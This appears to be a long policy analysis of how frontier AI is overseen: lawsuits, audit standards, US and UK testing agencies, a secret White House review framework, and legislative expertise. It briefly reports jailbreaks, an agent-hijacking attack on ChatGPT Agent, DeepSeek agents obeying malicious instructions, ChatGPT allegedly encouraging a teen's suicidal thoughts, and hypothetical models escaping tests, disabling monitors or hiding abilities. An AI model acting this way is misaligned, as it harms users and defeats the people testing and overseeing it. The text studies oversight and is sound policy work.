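In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, is helping to represent the family. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the lawsuit.

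A lawsuit by private people can force a company to hand over documents, which a campaign group cannot do by itself. If the Raine case reaches discovery, the family's lawyers can ask who decided to change the safeguards and what they knew. But somebody has to be hurt first, and a settlement can keep the documents secret. Lawsuits therefore suit harms with identifiable victims. If a model escapes its test environment and engineers catch it within the hour, there may be no victim to bring a case, even though the public would badly want to know about the escape.

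### Why audits need people from outside the industry

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that technical audits fail without continuing input from everyone with a stake in the system, including the public. Roughly, the argument is:

1. An auditor can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.
2. AI systems, and the ways people use them, change faster than a fixed list of tests.
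3. Some harms begin in the training data or in the way a company works, and a test of the finished model can miss them.
4. The people who build, use and live with a system notice different problems.

Auditors should therefore examine the whole process of development, and should keep consulting these groups instead of asking them once.

One of the paper's examples is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that ran several copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed a model that only produced text could not do this, so no internal audit had tested for it.

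This is a good argument against fixed lists of tests but a weaker one for consulting the public, because a clever programmer could have warned the auditors about AutoGPT. Cases like Raine's are better evidence for consulting the public. A tester checking whether a model helps with bioweapons is unlikely to simulate a months-long conversation with an unhappy teenager, but a parent or a school counselor might suggest it. One of the Index's reviewers complained that the industry's dangerous-capability tests were "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

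An engineered pandemic could affect everyone, and although most people can't help design tests for that risk, they still have a claim to help decide how much risk is too much. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that audit standards in general contain value judgments, so whoever writes them should first hear from everyone affected. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board to maintain audit standards, modeled on bodies in aviation, nuclear power and accounting. Such a board would give the public somewhere to send objections, though industry could capture it.

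The center's Miranda Bogen writes in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that useful assessments need clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and funding for independent oversight. Without these, she warns, vague terms allow "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but misses the real risks. The center has also said that auditors need enough independence, expertise and resources.

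A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have certain AI hiring tools audited for bias, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change much, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. A job applicant screened by such a tool could have pointed out that nobody outside the company would know whether an audit was due.

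### Access, money and power

Critics can fairly object that outsiders are judging companies whose most important records they can't read. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, observe that companies usually justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, and that these limits make it easier to overstate how responsible a company is. Some of the reasons are good, since nobody should publish a working recipe for a pathogen to prove that a model can write one.

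Bogen argues that each method of assessment gives up some access for credibility, or the reverse, so none is enough alone. An auditor inside the company sees more than an independent researcher but has more reason to keep the company happy. The researcher can publish what she likes, provided the company can't sue her or close her account for trying. Experts at a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, therefore asked for legal protection for outside evaluators. This would help with public models, but the public would still depend on whistleblowers, court orders and official auditors for information about unreleased ones.

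Money is a harder problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organizations, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move back and forth. He objects that the forum's independence standard doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He criticizes evaluators, but campaign groups can have the same weakness. Much of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021.

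A group with one big donor can still be right, and the best protection is to let readers check its work. The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades, so a reader who distrusts the panel can look up what Meta's policy says and disagree. A group that asks people to trust its private judgment needs to be much more open about its funding.

These groups also disagree about which harms matter. Encode is trying to stop AI from improving itself without human control, while the Center for Democracy & Technology also worries about civil rights and automated decisions on benefits. A legislator who wants to do nothing can cite the disagreement as a reason. But groups with different fears examine different problems, and more than a dozen groups with varied priorities still signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding standards.

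Finally, none of them can order a developer to do anything. They can persuade a legislature to give someone else that power, but companies can spend heavily to prevent it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's frontier AI bill. The Index's reviewers criticized OpenAI for its connection to the fund. Campaigners can still publish reports and meet legislators, but a legislator considering a new bill now has to consider whether it will bring a well-funded opponent at the next election.

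## Whether government agencies have the knowledge, speed and independence

Most people who want private auditors or self-governance still see a role for government, but they think it can't oversee frontier AI alone. They usually give some mix of five reasons. Developers know more about their models than officials do. Agencies can't match developers' pay. Rules take longer to write than new models take to build. A government's authority stops at its border, and politicians can interfere with its experts.

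The claims that government agencies lack the knowledge, speed and independence to regulate frontier AI are all at least partly true. It is harder to tell which of these problems would remain if a government spent more money or wrote a better law. If an agency lacks experts because its legislature gave it a tiny budget, a bigger budget may be a simpler remedy than a new auditing industry.

### The American and British testing agencies

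The Biden administration announced the American agency in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and in 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models and develops ways to measure them, but it can't license or fine developers. It gets access to models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release.

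CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including benefits and office space, the budget would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing. CAISSI has also lost staff. It hired a director in April, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as acting director.

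The UK AI Security Institute also opened in November 2023, inside the science and technology ministry. At the end of 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Ministers set it up without a statute, so it too relied on developers' consent. Google told Time that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But these jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, with the time needed rising from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released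 six months apart. In summer 2026 the institute warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

CAISI and its British counterpart do similar work and are the same age. The British agency has eight times the funding even though most frontier developers are American, which suggests that CAISI's size reflects a political choice more than a limit on what governments can do.

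### What developers know

An official who tests only the finished model doesn't have the developer's training data, discarded versions of the model, recent logs, or engineers who remember why a filter has a gap.

But officials can find flaws that developers miss. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent to take control of the computer it was using, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

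This suggests officials mainly lack access to records and time inside the company, and a legislature can give them both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room and read the maintenance logs. AB 1's embedded evaluators would have a similar role but come from outside government.

Access to a developer's records helps government inspectors learn some of what the developer knows, but they may not know which of ten thousand logs to read. Private auditors have the same problem. Hiring more officials also won't answer questions that nobody, including the developers, can answer yet, such as how to be sure that a model isn't hiding an ability.

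### Pay

The standard federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few researchers get offers like that, but an ordinary research job at a frontier developer can pay several times the maximum on the federal scale.

Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank regulators pay staff above the ordinary federal pay scale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. An AI agency with 200 specialists costing $500,000 each would need $100 million a year for them, which is ten times CAISI's budget but a very small part of federal spending.

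The UK institute hasn't tried to match the developers' pay. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and its senior hires have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will evidently take a large pay cut for early access to models and a chance to influence policy. They are less likely to do so if they expect officials to ignore their findings, or if they see a director fired after only days in the job.

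A government can also borrow staff from AI companies. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German outlet heise, describes the US Tech Force, a program begun in late 2025 under which nearly 30 AI companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each. heise also reports that most of these companies have donated to Donald Trump, directly or indirectly. Borrowing staff brings in up-to-date knowledge cheaply, but an engineer who will return to a developer has a reason to go easy on it. That makes it a bad way to staff a team that judges the engineer's employer, though it would be reasonable for a department that needs to secure its own computers.

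This limit looks the easiest of the five to fix with money, at least for an agency of a few hundred people. An agency that needed several thousand frontier researchers would have much more trouble, since that many may not be willing to leave their current jobs.

### How long rules take

In a typical federal rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to them, issues the final rule and often defends it in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

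By comparison, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the end of June 2026, according to 高. Its next major model, Astra, was out about ten weeks later, by September 9, when Gold (2026) mentioned its release in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The table shows how many models OpenAI could release during various government and standards processes if it kept up this pace.

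| Process | Length | OpenAI releases in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Fewer than one |
| Writing the framework for that review | About 60 days | Fewer than one |
| Federal review in the May 2026 draft of the order | Up to 90 days | One |
| Developing an ISO standard | About three years | About 16 |
| Making a federal rule, on average, in the 2009 sample | About four years | About 21 |

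One interval between two releases is weak evidence of a trend, and a new model doesn't always need a new rule. But at the average pace, an agency that began writing a detailed test for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 would finish in 2030.

The usual reply is that a rule can set a lasting duty and let the agency's staff choose the tests, much as Hadfield and Clark would let private verifiers choose them. Drug regulation works roughly this way. American law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness since 1962, and regulators have repeatedly changed their view of what makes a good trial. The drawback is that a rule of this kind is vague, as a duty of care is.

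### The June 2026 executive order

The US government showed in 2026 that it can move quickly. Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

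The order's text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
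3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals and utilities can strengthen their defenses before the model spreads further.

The 30 days therefore cover only the period before release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. At the pace shown in the table, OpenAI's next model would have been ready before a 90-day review ended.

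The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. It also rules out using the process to create a mandatory license. According to 高, officials told companies in August that they would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The process may be less voluntary than described. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led it to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, each approved individually by officials. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security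 risk.

The agencies finished the framework for these reviews on time, about 60 days after Trump signed the order. They skipped the public draft, the comments and the published final text, which take up much of the time in ordinary rulemaking. A private verifier can also update its tests quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public first. Some of government's slowness therefore comes from letting outsiders object, and a legislature can decide how much consultation to require. It seems sensible to require fairly little for individual tests, which go out of date anyway, and much more for the rules on who has to take them.

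### Borders

California can fine a developer in San Francisco but has little power over one in China, such as DeepSeek. The problem is worse for the UK, because nearly all the models that matter to its AI institute come from other countries.

Governments can extend their reach by controlling access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, but that means giving up hundreds of millions of potential users. Governments can also work together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the companies released them.

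Governments can easily test open-weight models from other countries, but the models are nearly impossible to recall. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models on its own computers, which it could do because the weights were public. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Publishing this finding may have deterred some customers, but it did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

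No budget will let a government agency enter a foreign developer's office, such as one in Hangzhou, without the company's permission. Private auditors need that permission too, so this limit is a weak argument for them. Their ability to work in several countries helps only with willing developers.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework for testing AI models was final but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Representatives of more than a dozen companies went to the White House the next day to review it. The public still hadn't seen it by September 10, when CBS published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

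According to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in a letter of October 30, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

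One of the exemptions officials cited for those seven pages covers classified information. But Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself was not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds were. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may include some of the classified details.

Hiding the tests makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA. These reasons don't apply to every part of such a framework. A start-up planning its first frontier model would want to know how to apply, how long the review takes and what officials may do with its weights, and those answers seem unlikely to help an attacker.

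More than two dozen groups made a similar case on September 9 in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signers range from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accept that some parts of the framework may need to stay secret, but want its standards, requirements and structure published. They warn that if only the largest developers know the rules, this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The groups also think Congress needs to see the framework because it is trying to write a law on the same subject.

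### Political control

On September 29, the day of the voluntary accord with developers, Trump signed another executive order. It requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the legal definition stays the same for now, but that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. If Congress adopted a new definition, existing AI laws could cover different systems. The order otherwise has little to do with safety, but it shows how easily a president can redirect an agency's time.

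Changes in who controls CAISSI matter more. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. By then CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

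Critics fear that the White House could weaken or withhold findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that an official changed a test result, but if the results are secret, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Officials could also use safety as a pretext for acting against a company they dislike. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic, 高 reports. The restrictions may have been justified, but Anthropic's customers can't tell without published standards.

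The British institute isn't independent of politicians either. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it kept publishing its findings on the risks it still studied. It seems reasonable for elected ministers to choose which risks their experts study, but much less so for them to decide what those experts conclude.

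A legislature could protect that distinction by requiring an agency to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, withholding only specific details. It could also give the director a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, although Trump has challenged protections of this kind in court. The publication rule is probably more useful, because it lets outsiders notice interference even if the director is a loyalist. Neither measure would stop a hostile government from underfunding the agency.

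Political control is therefore the most serious of the five limits, and the United States in 2026 is the best evidence of this. The risk of political control strengthens the case for also having someone outside government test models. Whether a private auditor would be more independent than a government agency depends largely on who hires and pays the auditor.

### What a private auditor can't do

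Government also has some advantages that private auditors can't buy, such as access to classified intelligence. If an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group has nearly worked out how to make a toxin but is stuck on one step, government testers can check whether a new model would help with that step. A private auditor would be unlikely to know which step to test, unless the government gave the auditor's staff security clearances and told them.

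Government's advantage in knowledge is clearest for nuclear weapons, because much of what a tester needs to know is secret by law. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced that they had built a filter to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in early tests. Anthropic could not easily have got the nuclear expertise for this work from an ordinary consulting firm.

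An agency can also compare developers. A private auditor sees only its own clients, and its contracts may forbid it from using what it learns at one company to judge another. If an agency examines five developers and four of them have caught their models disabling a monitoring tool, it can ask why the fifth has never checked for this. The agency needs access to all five to make this comparison, so the advantage is much greater when access is compulsory.

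When an agency publishes its test results, people outside government can use them to compare products. ABC News points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. A family can use that data to choose between two cars, but CAISI provides no equivalent for a hospital choosing between two AI models.

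### What would settle the dispute

Much of this argument rests on guesses that someone could test. To test the claim about knowledge, a government could give its own testers and two private evaluators the same unreleased model, with equal access and four weeks to examine it. Each team would file a sealed report. Six months after the model's release, a panel could open the reports and count how many of the serious flaws found since release each team had caught. This would work for jailbreaks and security holes, which turn up often, but not for rare catastrophes. If the government team did about as well as the private ones over several models, it would be hard to argue that government can't acquire the expertise.

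The argument about pay needs a longer trial. For three years, Congress could give CAISI the British institute's budget and the Securities and Exchange Commission's freedom to set salaries. If a third of the jobs were still empty at the end, the problem would seem to go well beyond funding. In the meantime, the British institute's figures on vacancies and departures would be useful.

To test whether its reviews are fast enough, an agency could record when it received each model, when it delivered its findings, when the developer released the model, and what the developer changed in between. Reviews that regularly finished after release would support the critics' case. So would reviews that finished on time but never led to changes, unless the models were already safe.

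Interference is the hardest to measure because the people responsible would try to hide it. An inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency) could compare the testers' original reports with what the agency published or told the developer. If these matched for a few years, under governments of both parties, that would answer much of the criticism. The American government is not currently publishing any reports to compare.

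## Where legislators get their technical expertise

Agencies and auditors check what the law requires them to check, so people with technical knowledge need to help write it. Legislators decide which models a law covers, what counts as a catastrophe and when an official may intervene, and many of the people who advise them on these choices favor a particular outcome.

A legislator with no expert to ask might not notice how much a single word changes a bill. Lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating draft bills in Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Under one draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers but refers to a "material" risk instead of an imminent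 one. Suppose tests suggest that a new model would give a terrorist group a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous virus within a year. That risk is surely material, but a company's lawyer could argue that it isn't imminent.

A few members of Congress have technical expertise themselves. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in AI. But nobody is an expert on everything Congress votes on. Representative Sean Casten says he is confident in judging energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

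### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, partly because it was relying on experts from the executive agencies whose spending it was supposed to oversee. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed OTA. When a committee asked for a study, OTA's staff convened a panel of experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. The report set out options and left the choice to Congress.

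OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). From 1985, Congress capped OTA's staff at 143, though OTA also used many contractors. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars.

Congress stopped funding the office that year, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow, since a study typically took 18 months to two years. Some conservatives also thought it was biased. In 1984 it published a skeptical paper on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw it. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said that OTA had simply concluded the technology wouldn't work as claimed. If an AI office found that voluntary testing misses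 dangerous models, opponents of regulation would probably call that finding partisan too.

Advocates of reviving OTA disagree about why it closed. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames House Speaker Newt Gingrich and conservative hostility to independent advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) blames low demand, saying too few members ever used the office. OTA's statute supports the second explanation. Only committee chairs, the governing board or the director could start a study, so an ordinary member had to go through one of them. The second explanation is also more useful for designing a successor, because designers can change the rules on who may request a study but have no control over who leads the House.

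Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The board could subpoena documents by majority vote, which might let Congress see an AI developer's records. But the statute forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, so OTA would have to rely on other people's tests of AI models.

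### What legislatures have now

The nearest American replacement is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO set up the team in 2019 with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The team writes long assessments and two-page summaries, and briefs congressional staff. Members of Congress can also ask the Congressional Research Service questions.

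*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee as GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some of them unfinished. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the environmental effects of generative AI. None of the eight titles mentions bioweapons or loss of control, which are among the main concerns of frontier AI laws. GAO is also shrinking. Brown asked for funding for 3,210 staff, about 10 percent fewer than in late 2024. In 2025 a House committee backed a 49 percent cut to GAO's budget, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, but Congress kept its funding flat.

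Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller than OTA was. Bennett (2026), who runs the office, describes how it works in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*. POST has 13 permanent staff and produces about 30 major briefings a year. A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship usually drafts each one, after reading the literature and interviewing up to 15 people. Academics, government departments and other interested groups then review the draft for accuracy and balance. Like OTA, POST makes no recommendations.

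Drawing on outside expertise lets a small office cover almost any subject. POST also has an AI specialist who spends three days a week in Parliament and the rest at a university. But a briefing takes three to six months, and Bennett says parliamentary researchers struggle to meet demand in time.

### Whether these offices change laws

The evidence that such offices change legislation is weak. POST counted 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited its work between January and July 2025. Three members cited its work in a single debate on AI in schools. These citations show that people found the work useful, but not that it changed a vote or a clause in a bill.

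Bennett also summarizes a 2023 systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues of how legislatures use evidence. It found that legislators use research to make decisions, to think about a problem and to support positions for strategic reasons. Some citations of POST's work may therefore come from legislators who had already made up their minds. The reviewers thought that stronger nonpartisan research services were likely to be "a promising way forward", but this doesn't show that such services improve laws.

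GAO has more specific evidence. Brown told the Senate that the 2026 spending bills contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's findings and recommendations. But this is GAO's own count, and her detailed examples mostly concern spending and management, not technology assessments. A legislature could learn more by offering technical briefings to a random half of its committees and comparing the two groups' bills, though a few dozen committees would be a small sample.

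### Attempts to rebuild

On October 29, 2026, Representatives Mark Takano and Jay Obernolte and three other members introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Congress had about two months left to pass the bill, and similar bills have failed.

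The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that Congress created, has drafted two alternatives and is looking for members to introduce them. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology team permanent and add a fellowship program. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser's office to direct members to existing experts.

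| Office or proposal | Staff | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OTA (closed in 1995) | Up to 143, plus contractors | $21.3 million in its peak year |
| GAO's technology team | 49 analysts in 2019, with plans for 140 | Part of GAO's budget |
| POST | 13 permanent, plus about 30 doctoral fellows a year | Part of Parliament's budget |
| Congressional Office of Technology (bill) | Could include experts on leave for up to a year | None specified; supporters most recently sought $6 million |
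| Tech FUTURES Act (draft) | More specialists and fellows for GAO's team | $13.4 million a year for ten years |

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $6 million would pay for 20. That could be enough to answer urgent questions about AI, but the office would also have to cover fusion, biotechnology and everything else. The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about speed, but it suits a question such as "what does this definition leave out?" better than one that needs new research.

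Borrowing staff from industry is riskier. An engineer on leave from an AI company might know where a draft law is weak but would have a reason to keep quiet about it. The office could avoid most of this problem by borrowing its AI specialists from universities.

### Fellows, commissions, hearings and lobbyists

Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists with members and committees of Congress. A fellow can read a bill overnight and explain it to the member in the morning, which is not possible with an outside report. But fellows usually leave after a year or so, and a program's funders can influence which problems its fellows care about. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk, has supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress.

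An expert commission can spend months on one subject, hear from people who disagree and publish its reasoning. Its weakness is that it usually finishes before the legislature does, so legislators may rewrite the bill when the experts are no longer advising them.

Hearings are better for putting people on the record than for teaching legislators. Committee leaders choose most of the witnesses, and each member typically gets about five minutes for questions. At a May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, what rules Congress should adopt and whether Altman would be qualified to administer them.

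Lobbyists are the easiest experts for legislators to find. Moran, citing the campaign group Issue One, writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. That is far more than GAO's 49 analysts, although the comparison is inexact because the lobbyists also work on taxes, antitrust and much else.

Legislators should consult lobbyists, who can ask a developer's engineers whether a proposed rule would work, but a legislator may have no way to check the answer. One remedy is to ask both a company's lobbyist and a campaign group that opposes the company what is wrong with the same clause. This works less well when both misunderstand the technology, or when one side has far more people to read drafts.

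### California, Virginia and Minnesota

California relied on an expert working group, which Governor Newsom asked for advice on frontier AI after vetoing SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues published the group's report in June 2025. Its 23 contributors, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote in a personal capacity. SB 53's findings borrow from the report. The campaign groups that sponsored SB 53 also provided expertise.

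The Legislature dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 even though the working group had recommended third-party evaluations, so a lack of advice doesn't explain the decision. Better-informed legislators might have made the same choice, because they also had to weigh industry opposition and the risk of another veto.

The people who supplied this knowledge are also in demand elsewhere. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, now works at Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify*, the follow-up report. Another contributor to the follow-up has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Cuéllar's later job suggests that a legislature can't count on the same independent experts being available when it amends the law, though the job doesn't show that his advice was biased.

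As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have had a state agency license private verifiers called independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *Va. Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026). Legislators turned the bill into a study by their own Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a permanent legislative body. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gives the commission until November 1, 2026, to consider six matters, including how serious the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, and what an IVO system would cost. The commission must examine licensing only if it first recommends an IVO framework.

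It is sensible to study whether AI safety can be measured before licensing people to measure it. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provides only $25,000 for the study, about one month's pay for a specialist earning $300,000 a year. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science has a total budget of $486,878 for the year, so it depends on outsiders for much of its knowledge. In 2025 it heard from ten experts from industry and academia, according to its *JCOTS 2025 Annual Report*.

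Advocates who advise legislators already have a result in mind. The Transparency Coalition says its staff commented on bill language in Illinois and testified on California's audit bills. Its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes Virginia's HB 797 as directing the commission to recommend legislation to license IVOs, although the act leaves the commission free to recommend against them. A legislator who relied on that summary would wrongly think Virginia had already decided in favor of licensing.

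A Minnesota legislative committee's file on IVOs includes promotional material arguing that direct regulation is too rigid for AI and that lawmakers without technical training risk writing clumsy rules. The material lists the advantages of IVOs but not the difficulties, such as how a state would tell a good verifier from a bad one. The file doesn't show whether the material influenced anyone, but a committee with no technical staff would have trouble identifying these difficulties on its own.

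### Writing the rules or delegating them

Supporters of a new congressional office think better-informed legislators could write good rules themselves. Hadfield and Clark, who proposed regulatory markets, think legislatures can't keep up with the technical details and should set goals for others to meet. The two sides disagree partly about which details go out of date.

Some technical rules become outdated quickly, however good a legislature's advisers are. At OpenAI's pace of model releases in the summer of 2026, an 18-month Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) study would have spanned about eight releases. A particular jailbreak test written into law would soon be obsolete. A computation threshold lasts longer but still needs regular revision.

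Other choices can last for decades. A technical adviser could have spotted in 2025 that SB 53's reporting duty doesn't clearly cover stolen model weights, and legislators could have fixed that gap without forecasting what models could do in 2026. They also don't need such a forecast to decide who may inspect a developer, who may stop a release and whether contractors count as whistleblowers.

Legislators also need expertise to delegate. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law merely because that reading is reasonable. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to define that discretion more clearly. Legislators also have to set a measurable goal. California's SB 813 sets no such goal, so the state agency could build a working system for approving independent verification organizations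 (IVOs) and still not know how safe an approved model should be.

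## What an outside audit of an AI developer can establish

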